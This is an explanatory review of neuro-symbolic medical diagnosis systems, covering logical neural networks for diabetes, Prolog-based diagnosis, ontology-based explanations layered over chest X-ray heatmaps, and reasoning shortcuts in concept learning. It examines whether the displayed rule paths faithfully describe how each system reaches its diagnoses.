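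Suppose a rule has β = 1 and two conditions, A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. With both weights equal to 1, the result is 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0, as expected for "A and B" when B is almost false. If training changes the weight of B to 0.05, the result is 1 − 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.855. Even if B dropped to 0, the output would fall only to 0.85. The rule is still written "A and B", but its output depends almost entirely on A. A screen that shows only the rule in words therefore misstates the computation, which the formula with its weights would show faithfully.

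Developers can add constraints that keep the operator close to ordinary logic. *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives constraints that, with β = 1, would require every weight to be at least 1, which rules out the weight of 0.05. But the weights in the paper's diagram of two trained models run from about 0.50 to 0.87. Either training did not strictly enforce the constraints or the diagram shows rescaled weights, and a reader needs to know which to interpret the rule.

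Lu and colleagues used logical neural networks to predict diabetes. They had eight measurements for each of 768 women of the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of the disease. They wrote five rules by hand, learned the weights and thresholds from 80% of the records, and tested on the rest. Their "multi-pathway" rule predicts diabetes if a woman's age and family-history score are both high, or if glucose, insulin, body mass index, skin thickness, blood pressure and number of pregnancies are all high. The "comprehensive" rule has two similar branches with fewer conditions, and the "family-insulin" rule has a single branch with three conditions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate of the five standard methods they used for comparison.

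| Model | Accuracy | Chance of scoring a random woman with diabetes above one without | Share of women with diabetes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-pathway rule | 80.5% | 84.6% | 60.0% |
| Comprehensive rule | 80.5% | 84.0% | 52.7% |
| Family-insulin rule | 64.9% | 65.1% | 3.6% |
| Random forest | 77.0% | 83.4% | 58.8% |

The two best rules were about as good as the random forest, and perhaps slightly better. But the comparison may not be like for like, because Lu and colleagues probably scored the rules and the standard methods on different sets of women. The rules' accuracies correspond to whole numbers of women out of 154, the size of the test set, while the standard methods' accuracies correspond to whole numbers out of 768 but not out of 154. Even if the comparison is fair, a lead of 3.6 percentage points amounts to only five or six women in the test set.

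Lu and colleagues describe the learned weights and thresholds as direct insight into how each measurement contributes. The weights and thresholds do show this for the formula, but the thresholds are easy to misread as medical cut-offs. In the comprehensive rule, the threshold for glucose is about 58, while the median in the data is 117. The researchers suggest that low thresholds compensate for the strictness of a rule with many conditions. That makes sense as an account of training, but with a threshold this low, a woman can satisfy "glucose above threshold" with an ordinary reading.

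The truth value of "glucose is high" rises gradually with the measurement, with no jump at the threshold. The model computes it as f × σ(f − θ), where f is the measurement, θ is the threshold and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero. If glucose is scaled so that the highest reading in the data, 199, becomes 1, a woman with the median reading gets a truth value of only 0.34, although she is far above the threshold, and a woman exactly at the threshold gets 0.15. The printed comparison "glucose > 58" doesn't show this gradual change, so a doctor would need the formula to check a particular prediction.

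Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one disease in a small group and that the rules depend on expert judgement, which can introduce bias. They also did not test whether doctors could read the rules correctly.

### Systems published in 2026

Several recent systems still give the symbolic layer a central role, but they differ in how much of the final answer it produces.

In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026), Fan, Cai and colleagues use GPT-4o to extract symptoms from patients' descriptions. Each symptom gets a weight, so that mild breathlessness counts for less than severe breathlessness. Rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, then combine the weighted symptoms, and the software adjusts the results for how common each disease is. On hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, the top-ranked diagnosis was correct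 in 57.2% of cases, against 53.3% for GPT-4o alone. On patients' questions to an online medical service, the combined system did worse than GPT-4o alone, at 47.0% against 49.9%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to vague descriptions, from which GPT-4o could not extract clear symptoms for the rules.

Prolog can record which rules it ran, but Fan and colleagues instead prompt a language model to write the explanation as a proof tree, based on the statements, rules and weights. The tree may well be accurate, but Prolog did not produce it, and they report no comparison with Prolog's own record. The checks they do report rely on GPT-4o, which also extracted the symptoms. It estimated that 0.65% to 1.28% of those symptoms were wrong, and it scored the explanations 3.2 to 3.7 out of 4 for consistency with the case.

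One of the paper's example rules shows how a reader can misunderstand even a genuine Prolog trace. The rule suggests stable angina if a patient has chest pain on exertion and a risk factor such as smoking, and does *not* have raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In Prolog, this kind of "not" succeeds whenever the program cannot prove the statement, so the rule applies both to patients with a normal troponin test and to patients who were never tested. A doctor who reads "troponin not raised" will probably assume the patient was tested. Fan and colleagues list other limitations: the hand-written rules miss much of the variety of real illness, experts have to set the symptom scales, and the system does not represent how symptoms develop over time.

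The training-free reasoner behind Das's explanation engine handles missing tests more carefully, because it excludes unmeasured findings from the score and reports separately how complete the evidence is. But clustering, not the score, determines the diagnoses in the published accuracy figures. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* describes how the program reduces each patient to four numbers, three for how well the findings match the disease and one for completeness. The K-means algorithm then divides all the patients in a dataset into two clusters, and the program labels one positive and the other negative. Each cluster's position depends on everyone in the dataset, so a patient's label could change when other patients are added or removed, even if the patient's own trace stays the same. Explaining the label therefore requires information about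 the other patients as well as the trace, which explains only the score.

F1 ranged from 0.634 to 0.996 across six datasets. It combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct. For influenza, F1 was 0.842, but the input included PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, which matched the reference diagnoses exactly. Removing PCR alone made no difference because rapid antigen tests remained. When Das removed both, F1 fell to 0.555. The higher score therefore mainly shows that the reasoner can use the result of a conclusive test. Das states that the study does not establish prospective clinical validity and that the two-cluster method is not a validated decision rule.

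In *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment*, Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026) use rules without any neural network. Their subject is cerebral visual impairment, in which a child sees poorly because of a problem in the brain's visual pathways. The system looks for abnormal eye movements, a reduced visual field and abnormal electrical responses to visual stimuli. An expert gave these findings weights of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the software combines them as

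support = 1 − (1 − 0.80)(1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.70) = 0.985.

A doctor can easily mistake a score of 0.985 for a 98.5% probability of the disorder. Miladinović and colleagues warn against this because the weights are design choices that nobody has calibrated against diagnoses. The score also depends on which examinations a child could complete. A child with abnormal eye movements who could not cooperate with the other two tests cannot score above 0.80, however severe the impairment.

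Of the 62 children in the study, 54 had at least one path that supported the disorder. The paper notes that counting the children with at least one of the three abnormal findings gives the same number. The software adds a record of which findings support the conclusion and whether several of them agree. The most difficult judgement is an input to the rules. Each rule requires that problems in the eye or the front part of the visual pathway do not sufficiently explain the child's poor vision. Two clinicians on the team decided this for each child, and all 62 met the requirement. The path records their decision as a single fact, without their reasoning.

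Miladinović and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent diagnosis to compare with the output, so they report no accuracy. They also acknowledge that no outside experts reviewed the rules, and that they did not test the system at another hospital or study whether it helps clinicians.

### Faithful paths from faulty medical knowledge

Like the toy rule for heart failure, any of these systems can give a faithful path that is medically wrong. One cause is incomplete knowledge. Some of the online patients in Fan and colleagues' study had diseases that were missing from the knowledge base, so no chain of rules could have reached the right answer. When the researchers removed these cases, along with others that had unreliable labels or unsuitable text, the system's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.0%. A hospital cannot remove such patients in advance. ReCLLaMA, one of the existing programs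 Das considered comparing with the training-free reasoner, had a reasoning graph of 258 conditions that did not include dengue, malaria or influenza. A program with that graph could not correctly diagnose a patient with dengue, though it could still give a well-documented path to another disease.

Mapping errors arise when a developer connects local data to the wrong concept. One of Das's dengue datasets has a column named MAL, which stands for malaise, a general feeling of illness. Das mapped it correctly, as a finding that weakly supports dengue. Someone in a hurry might have read it as malaria and entered it as a finding that excludes dengue. Under the reasoner's rules, an excluding finding sets a disease's score to zero unless a conclusive finding overrides it. The trace would then have accurately shown that the program ruled out dengue because of malaria, even though the patient only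 felt unwell.

Knowledge can also go out of date. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was reasonable for its time, but US guidance now accepts short courses of doxycycline, a related drug, in young children. A program that applied the old rule to the whole class of drugs would withhold an acceptable treatment and cite a genuine rule as its reason. Das notes that the training-free reasoner's knowledge does not adapt automatically when diseases, populations or laboratory practices change. Clancey later suggested that the justification stored with a rule should record what was wrong with the previous version and how people were using it. Whoever maintains the rules could then see when the original reason no longer holds.

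The size of the losses is harder to establish, but one experiment gives an idea of how much information can be lost when somebody translates a patient's record into ontology terms. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested their language model, RaDaR, on patients with rare diseases at several hospitals. At three of the hospitals, they gave the model either the full clinical record or only a list of the patient's phenotype terms, which name the observed abnormalities. The table shows how often the model's first five suggestions included the correct disease.

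| Hospital | Full record | Phenotype terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing Hospital | 84.1% | 55.6% |

Because the same model made both sets of diagnoses, the difference comes from the input. Chen and colleagues found cases in which the terms were inaccurate or the conversion had dropped important information. They had trained RaDaR mainly on free text, so part of the fall may come from the less familiar format of a bare list of terms. The figures therefore do not measure the ontology's error rate or distinguish missing concepts from misread notes. They do indicate how much information a rule engine might lack before it applies its first rule. A path built from the remaining terms would not show the doctor what was lost.

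## Systems in which the ontology is used in training, beside the network or after it

Unlike MYCIN, many recent systems described as neuro-symbolic would still produce a diagnosis without their rules, because a neural network does some or all of the diagnosing. Their developers use medical knowledge to train the network, put it in a symbolic branch that contributes to the diagnosis alongside the network, or use it to write an explanation after the network has finished. One way to tell these uses apart is to consider what would change if someone deleted the ontology from the finished software and ran the same patients again.

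| Where the medical knowledge is | What deleting it would change | What a displayed rule can describe |
|---|---|---|
| In training only | Nothing, because training has already fixed the weights | An aim of the training |
| In a branch beside the network | The diagnoses of some patients | A real step, but only for those patients |
| In a narrative written afterwards | Only the explanation | How well the finished diagnosis fits medical knowledge |

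The first premise of the transparency argument is that the displayed path produced the output. This premise is therefore false by design when a system uses the ontology only in training or only in the narrative. With a symbolic branch, the premise may hold for some patients but not others. Some systems use the ontology in several of these places, so the premise has to be checked for each component.

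### Rules as a training penalty

To use a rule in training, a developer can turn it into a penalty. Take the toy rule that cardiomegaly and pleural effusion imply heart failure, and suppose that a network gives these three labels scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. One simple penalty is the amount by which heart failure falls short of the weaker finding:

penalty = max(0, min(0.9, 0.8) − 0.3) = 0.5.

The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce

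total loss = classification error + λ × penalty,

where λ determines how much the rule counts. After training, the software no longer computes the penalty. The rule has influenced the weights, but nothing forces the network to obey it for a new patient. The network may also have learned to avoid the penalty by lowering its score for cardiomegaly instead of raising the one for heart failure.

Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026) tried this in *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, with a small network that detects cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, on MRI scans. They had only 19 patients and hoped that medical rules would make up for the lack of data. The penalty and a related technique, which uses the rules to create difficult training examples, produced small gains that varied greatly with the choice of test patients. Using medical knowledge to choose the network's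 inputs helped more consistently. Even a large gain would show only that the rules improved the training, not that the network applies them to a particular patient.

### A symbolic branch beside the network

In *XAI-MeD*, Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) use medical knowledge to help make the decision itself. One task is to grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4. For each grade, they train two yes-or-no classifiers. One is a vision transformer, a neural network that works directly on the image. The other uses clinical guidelines, demographic data and the visible damage, such as bleeding, that a separate neural network has detected. An algorithm arranges the ten classifiers in a decision tree.

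A transformer at the top of the tree separates grade 0 from the rest, so the knowledge-based classifiers are not used to diagnose patients it places in grade 0. For the other patients, transformers identify grades 1 and 3, and knowledge-based classifiers identify grades 2 and 4.

The knowledge clearly affects the results. Urooj and colleagues trained the system on three of four public image collections and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each collection. Average accuracy was 68.0% for the combined system, 61.2% for the transformers alone and 63.7% for the knowledge-based classifiers alone. On one collection, however, the knowledge-based classifiers did better alone (60.7%) than in combination (53.1%). The combined system's advantage over its neural branch was larger in the second task, finding the area of the brain where a patient's epileptic seizures begin. The combined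 system reached 84.6%, against 46.1% for the neural branch alone.

The clinician, however, reads a text that GPT-4 writes from the final diagnosis, the knowledge-based features and some clinical facts. Even if a transformer decided the grade, GPT-4 still receives a list of lesions and can present them as the reason. A record of the patient's route through the tree would be more faithful, but many of its entries would show only that a transformer's output was positive. Even the knowledge-based classifiers are hard to interpret, because each adds up the results of many small decision trees.

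### NEURON: an ontology as numbers and as narrative

NEURON, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' system for predicting deaths among patients with acute heart failure, uses SNOMED CT twice. SNOMED CT first supplies inputs to the prediction, in addition to 18 ordinary variables such as age and blood pressure. Some of these inputs count how many of the patient's codes fall into each broad category. Others form an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that summarises where the patient's codes lie in the "is a" hierarchy. With the added inputs, the best of four models ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 77% of the time, up from 73%, so removing SNOMED CT would change some predictions.

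But Chandrasekaran and colleagues cannot translate any of the 32 numbers into clinical terms. When they use a method called SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, they therefore merge the contributions of all 32 into a single "latent driver". A language model writes the narrative from the SHAP results, the patient's notes, a table of clinical thresholds, and SNOMED CT concepts that the software looks up for that patient. A reader who sees a SNOMED CT concept in the narrative cannot tell whether it affected the prediction through the embedding.

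The prompt also forbids the language model to mention SHAP or the model's internal mechanics, which makes the text easier to read but harder to trace. In the published example, the narrative attributes the patient's low oxygen level to probable fluid in the lungs. That inference does not come from the mortality model, which only computes a risk of death.

A second language model compared the narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP results, scoring both from 0 to 1.

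| Criterion | SHAP as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The narrative does much better on the last three criteria, but the difference in faithfulness is far smaller than the variation between runs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the language models sometimes invented information. In some runs, a smaller model reported that a patient was receiving two heart drugs when the patient was receiving neither. The researchers recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP and plan to evaluate them with clinicians.

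### From a heatmap to an "ontology support score"

The chest X-ray system of Almughamisi and colleagues, the source of the toy rule for heart failure, uses its ontology only after the network has finished, and they call its explanatory components "post hoc". They also designed a training penalty for attention outside the chest, but set its weight to zero because they lacked anatomical outlines for some images. The system works in five steps.

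1. Two neural networks process the X-ray, and a final layer combines their results into 15 probabilities, one for each of 14 abnormalities and one for "no finding".
2. For each abnormality that the system reports, a method called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image.
3. The software measures how much of the heat lies in the lungs, over the heart and in other regions.
4. Rules compare these measurements with the typical location of the abnormality.
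5. The software displays the result as an "ontology support score" with a short narrative.

The probabilities are final after step 1. Averaged over the 15 labels, the network scores a random image with the label above a random image without it about 95% of the time (a macro-AUROC of 0.9525). Deleting the ontology would change neither this figure nor any patient's result.

Grad-CAM estimates which parts of an image raised the score for a label. It works on a convolutional network, which builds up its description of an image from small local patterns. Late in such a network, the image has become a stack of small grids, each of which responds to a different pattern. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates a weight w, the average effect on the label's score of slightly increasing the grid's values. The heat at position (i, j) is then

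heat(i, j) = max(0, w₁A₁(i, j) + w₂A₂(i, j) + …),

where A₁(i, j) is the value of the first grid at that position. With two grids, weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and values of 2 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The software finally rescales the map so that its hottest point is 1. A heatmap for a doubtful finding can therefore look as intense as one for a near-certain finding.

In this system, the heatmap covers only one of the classifier's two networks. The grids belong to the convolutional network, but the final layer adds that network's contribution to one from a vision transformer. If the convolutional network adds 1 to the score for effusion and the transformer adds 2, the total of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%. If the transformer instead subtracts 4, the total is −3 and the probability is 5%, but the heatmap is identical. The transformer is unlikely to be a minor component,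 since it did slightly better than the convolutional network when Almughamisi and colleagues trained each alone (0.9240 against 0.9163).

The heatmap for the convolutional half is more exact than usual. The final layer uses only the average of each grid, so the heat values add up to exactly that network's contribution to the score until the software removes the negative ones and rescales the map.

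### How the rules use the heatmap

To turn the heatmap into words, the software compares it with outlines of the lungs and heart from a public dataset called CheXmask. It calculates what fraction of the heat lies inside these outlines, over the heart, in the upper or lower lungs, and near the pleura (the lining around the lungs). It combines these fractions with the classifier's probability for the label.

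Each of these numbers becomes a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The rule for pleural effusion requires the heat to be low in the chest, near the pleura and inside the lungs, and the classifier's probability to be high enough. The four degrees are multiplied to give the rule's support, so 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 would give about 0.65. If the degree for the probability were 0.5 instead of 1.0, the support would fall to about 0.32. High support doesn't independently confirm the diagnosis, because the classifier's own confidence is one of the inputs.

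Almughamisi and colleagues give detailed results for two patients, one with an enlarged aorta and one with the other three findings.

| Finding | Probability | Heat outside lungs and heart | Ontology support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic enlargement | 0.995 | 40.8% | 0.95 |
| Infiltration | 0.67 | 47.0% | 0.88 |
| Lung opacity | 0.94 | 41.3% | 0.60 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.99 | 56.1% | 0.95 |

The heat outside the outlines is not necessarily a fault. Part of the aorta lies between the lungs and outside the heart, and the hottest area in the first patient overlapped the box radiologists drew around the abnormality. For the effusion, Almughamisi and colleagues suggest that the heat spread towards the diaphragm, which is close to where fluid collects.

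The rule that supported the aortic finding is harder to defend, because it was a "generic pulmonary" rule, about the lungs, while the system's own ontology places aortic enlargement at the aorta. The screen therefore shows very strong support for a diagnosis from a rule about a different organ.

### What the localisation figures measure

Almughamisi and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the radiologists' boxes across the dataset. They took the hottest 20% of each image and counted a hit if this area shared even one pixel with the box. The hit rate was 99.94%, but 20% of the image is about 29,500 pixels, so even a vague heatmap will usually count as a hit.

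For this reason, they prefer a stricter measure, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. The average IoU was 0.43, a moderate overlap. If the hot area and the box each covered 100 squares and shared 60 of them, the IoU would be 60/140, or about 0.43, and 40 squares of each would lie outside the other.

Some of the IoU figures also look too high for the method described. The hot area always fills 20% of the image, so a box that fills 2% cannot have an IoU above 2/20, or 0.10. The reported average of 0.43 for nodules and masses would require boxes that fill at least 8.6% of the image on average. On a standard film of 35 by 43 cm, that is a square about 11 cm wide, but a lung nodule is at most 3 cm across. Unless these images typically contained several lesions or very large masses, the calculation must have differed from the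 published description.

### A possible use as a warning

The ontology layer could still be useful as a warning. Suppose the network predicts a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, but its heatmap is concentrated over the heart. The rules would give low support, and the radiologist would have a reason to look again. In the published examples, lung opacity has a high probability but a support of only 0.60. Almughamisi and colleagues suggest that such differences may help users judge whether a prediction is anatomically convincing. The support score could work as a warning without describing how the network reached its diagnosis, as long as it is low more often when the network is wrong.

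The evidence for the ontology layer consists of individual examples, which don't show whether predictions with high support are wrong less often than those with low support. Comparing error rates between the two groups would test this. The same paper reports error rates for another component, which detects unsuitable images. That component flagged all 400 X-rays of limbs and wrongly flagged 14 of 400 chest X-rays.

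The warning would also miss an important kind of error, findings that the network fails to report. In the second patient, the radiologists had also marked pleural thickening, but the network did not report it, so the system produced no heatmap or narrative for it. Such omissions are common. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a widely used type of network on images from the CheXpert dataset. Of the 5,280 possible findings that the network did not flag, 595 were present.

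### How reliable heatmaps are

Any fault in the heatmap carries over into the fractions, the rules and the narrative. Heatmaps that show which parts of an image mattered are called saliency maps, and radiology researchers have tested them for years. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) reports that on chest X-rays, common methods such as Grad-CAM often fail tests of reproducibility and of sensitivity to the network's weights.

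To test whether a heatmap depends on the trained weights, a researcher replaces some of them with random numbers and produces the heatmap again. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change, because part of that learning is now gone. If it stays much the same, it may mainly reflect the shapes in the image. The November 2026 study of classifier errors at a new hospital includes this test on 200 chest X-rays, so some researchers still think it is worth checking each network.

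Heatmaps are particularly hard to interpret when there is nothing to find. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares several heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. For a scan with a malignant tumour, most methods highlighted the tumour, although Grad-CAM's heatmap was more spread out. For a scan without a lesion, the highlighted areas varied more between methods. The same difficulty arises when a chest X-ray system reports "no finding", because a normal result has no particular location.

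A heatmap can highlight artefacts, meaning image features unrelated to the disease, even when the diagnosis is correct. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray classifier, all from images that it had classified correctly. The heat at least partly matched the expected area in 95 of them, but the clinicians saw heat on artefacts in 9.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* acknowledges that doctors' approval shows only that a heatmap is plausible, although experts reported more trust after seeing the heatmap in 86.7% of its evaluations. Grad-CAM remains popular because its maps are easy to display, but the systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that such maps can be unstable and can change with how the software prepares the image. It recommends treating them as an aid to decisions, not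 as proof that a model is safe.

Attention maps may partly explain the half of the chest X-ray classifier that Grad-CAM leaves out. *xAI-CV* also describes a pneumothorax study in which maps drawn from a transformer's attention weights located the abnormality better than Grad-CAM, and physicians rated them higher. A system with two networks could show one map for each. But attention weights can be unfaithful too, as DeYoung and colleagues found for text, so the attention map would need its own tests.

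### A chest X-ray system that removes the heat outside the organs

Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Early Diagnosis*, describe a similar system that does use anatomy in training. Its network learns to reproduce the outlines of the lungs and heart as well as to classify the image, which encourages it to rely on those organs. Macro-AUROC was 0.9012 with this extra task and 0.8821 for the same pair of networks without it. The benefit is stored in the weights, so deleting the outlines after training would not remove it.

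The ontology again comes after the network, in a module that the paper labels a "Post Hoc Neuro-Symbolic Explainer". Yet the paper's discussion section calls explainability "constitutive", meaning an essential part of the system's reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with that label. The results do not resolve this. Macro-AUROC is 0.9056 for the full system and 0.9012 without the explanatory components. The paper remarks that the figure "barely moves", but removing a purely post hoc module could not change it at all, so the networks compared probably differed in their training as well.

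A more serious problem is that the software removes all heat outside the organs before the rules use a heatmap, by multiplying the heatmap by the organs' outline. For the network described earlier, which diagnosed heart failure from a metal marker in the corner of the film, this step would erase the heat over the marker, the doctor's only clue that something was wrong. The rules would then describe whatever faint heat remained over the heart and lungs.

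The paper's main evidence that the network attends to the right places is that, on average, 95% of the heat lies within the lungs and heart. The multiplication also casts doubt on this evidence, because any network would score near 100% if the heat was measured afterwards. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers measured it before or after. It also reports that radiologists found the narratives consistent with normal diagnostic reasoning, with 96% agreement, but this too is evidence only that the narratives are plausible.

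For cardiomegaly, the module calculates its initial confidence without the heatmap, using the outlines to divide the area of the heart by the area of the chest. This ratio is a sensible measurement and could serve as a second opinion. If the network reports an enlarged heart and the ratio is small, one of them is probably wrong. But the ratio does not depend on what the network responded to, so it cannot explain the network's decision.

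### Doctor XAI: using an ontology to probe a network

A post hoc method's use of an ontology can depend more directly on the network's behaviour. Doctor XAI, an earlier method described in the review *Towards Transparent Healthcare*, explains the predictions of Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts a patient's next visit from their medical history. Doctor XAI finds real patients with similar histories, then alters their records to create artificial patients. ICD-9, an ontology of diseases, helps keep these changes medically meaningful. In ICD-9, for instance, two forms of diabetes are more closely related than diabetes and a broken arm. Doctor AI makes a prediction for each artificial patient, and a simpler model that people can read learns to imitate those predictions.

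Deleting the disease hierarchy would leave Doctor AI's predictions unchanged, so the explanation is still post hoc. But a tester can measure how well the simple model imitates the network. If the two agree on 95 of 100 new artificial patients, a doctor knows roughly how often the explanation would fail to match the network's prediction in similar cases. The two models could still rely on different information. If nearly all the patients who take insulin also have a code for diabetes, one model could use the drug and the other the code, and their predictions would rarely differ.

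## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

A single neuro-symbolic system can also have a mismatch like the one between Doctor XAI's simple model and the network. It may apply its rules exactly as displayed and reach the right diagnoses while its "effusion" symbol responds to something other than fluid around the lung. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and it makes the second premise of the transparency argument false. Such shortcuts are part of the more general problem of symbol grounding, which is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for.

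### Learning findings from the diagnosis alone

The risk is greatest when nobody labels the findings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the subject, describes the usual set-up. The concept extractor turns an input x into concepts c, such as "cardiomegaly present, effusion absent", and the symbolic layer applies the prior knowledge K, a fixed set of rules, to derive the label y. The training data usually contain only x and y, because having experts label every concept is expensive. Developers therefore rely on the rules to make the network learn the right concepts.

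In systems that use probabilistic logic, the score for a label is the total probability of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

p(y | x) = sum of p(c | x) over every combination c that gives y under K.

Training raises this score for the correct label. Suppose the rule requires both cardiomegaly and effusion, and a film shows only an effusion, so the correct label is negative. One network gives a probability of 0.98 to "only effusion" and 0.02 to "both". Another gives 0.98 to "only cardiomegaly" and 0.02 to "both". Each network scores 0.98 for the negative label, so training does not favor the first over the second.

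In the standard example, a self-driving car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car whenever it should, but its explanation for some stops is a red light that isn't there. The confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on towards pedestrians.

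*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that reasoning shortcuts can survive even if the training data contain every possible combination of concepts. In the earlier example, by contrast, the network diagnosed heart failure from a metal marker that happened to appear in one hospital's films, and a more varied collection would have exposed this shortcut.

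### Counting what two findings could mean

With two findings, it is possible to count the shortcuts by hand. Suppose a hospital has labelled its films only as positive or negative, where positive means that cardiomegaly and effusion are both present. The count needs several assumptions:

- The labels contain no errors, and each film shows clearly which findings are present.
- Films with all four combinations of findings occur in training.
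- The network is flexible enough to learn any way of reporting the findings, and it treats all films with the same true findings alike.
- After training, it predicts every label correctly.

A remapping specifies which combination of findings the network outputs for each true combination. With four possible outputs for each of four true combinations, there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. A film that shows both cardiomegaly and an effusion has a positive label, which only the output "both present" produces. A film that shows only cardiomegaly, only an effusion or neither has a negative label, which any of the other three outputs produces. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings preserve every label. One is the intended remapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

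| What the developer adds | Both present | Only cardiomegaly | Only effusion | Neither | Remappings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Labels for cardiomegaly on every film | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Labels for both findings on every film | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, when a film shows only cardiomegaly, the network must output cardiomegaly, and it must output no effusion to keep the label negative. When the heart is normal, the label is negative whatever the network outputs for effusion, so two options remain for each of the last two kinds of film. The symbol "effusion" could therefore mean almost anything in patients with normal hearts.

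Using separate extractors also reduces the count to 1, if each receives only the evidence for its own finding. Each extractor can then map the true state of its finding, present or absent, to an output in four ways, which makes 16 pairs. Films with both findings have a positive label, so each extractor must output "present" when its finding is there. On a film with only an effusion, the effusion extractor therefore outputs "present", and the cardiomegaly extractor must output "absent" or the predicted label would be wrongly positive. For the same reason, the effusion extractor must output "absent" on films with only cardiomegaly.

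This result depends on the training data. If no training film showed an effusion without cardiomegaly, the heart extractor could output cardiomegaly for every patient, and two remappings would remain. Separation is also difficult on real films because a large effusion can hide the heart's border.

The simplest shortcut swaps the two names. For a patient with only an effusion, the screen shows "cardiomegaly present, effusion absent", followed by a correct negative result. If a radiologist notices the fluid and correctly changes "effusion" to "present", the system now has both findings and switches to a false positive. Yet the ability to correct individual symbols is one of the main advantages that developers claim for these systems.

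In another of the 26 shortcuts, the network reports neither finding when the film is negative. Its symbol "cardiomegaly" means "cardiomegaly and an effusion", so the network has already combined the two findings before the rule runs.

All 27 remappings report both findings correctly on positive films. An auditor who checked only the paths of patients with a positive result would therefore find no errors, whichever shortcut the network had learned. Only the negative films are informative, particularly those with exactly one finding. Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. If 15% of the test films show exactly one finding, a network that swaps the names still gets each finding right on 85% of films.

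Although 26 of the 27 remappings are shortcuts, a network will not necessarily learn one 96% of the time, because some remappings may be much easier to learn than others. The number of remappings grows quickly with the number of combinations that share a label. Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that M such combinations multiply the count by Mᴹ. A rule that requires three findings has seven negative combinations, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings.

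### When the rules determine the meanings

According to the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues, the count depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. The toy case shows the effect of changing the last three. Changing the rules can also reduce the count. If every combination of findings led to a different label, a network that predicted every label correctly would necessarily have the right concepts. Diagnostic rules rarely have this form, because one diagnosis covers many different patients.

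One of the two lines of theory in the overview concerns identifiability, which here means whether perfect predictions are enough to determine the concepts. Perfect predictions are not enough, even with unlimited data, if two combinations of concepts lead to the same label and the network is fully flexible. But if only the intended remapping remains, any network with the best possible score has learned the intended concepts, provided that the symbolic layer becomes less confident when the network spreads its probability across combinations with different labels. Probabilistic logic meets this condition.

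The other line of research, learning theory, concerns how large the error on concepts can be when the error on labels is small. Yang and colleagues used a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes without an upper bound. They proved that the concept error can be unlimited even when the label error is zero, unless each label in the data corresponds to a single combination of concepts. Wang and colleagues proved a limit for inputs with k separate parts, such as k handwritten digits. If the same extractor reads every part and the rules meet a further condition, the concept error is at most roughly the k-th root of the label error. With two parts and a label error of 1%, that limit is about 10%, so the concepts can still be much less accurate than the labels. The result does not cover the toy case, because cardiomegaly and effusion are different concepts and need different extractors.

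These results assume that the true concepts determine the label, which is often false in medicine. Suppose a hospital trained the toy system on doctors' diagnoses of heart failure, and some of the patients with that diagnosis had no effusion. The rule can produce the correct diagnosis for them only if the network reports an effusion that isn't there. Training would then favor the false finding over the true one, which is worse than treating them equally.

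A developer might prefer to check the rules before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, do this by looking for every assignment of names to network outputs that satisfies the rules. In one example, four outputs must stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, but only one is intended.

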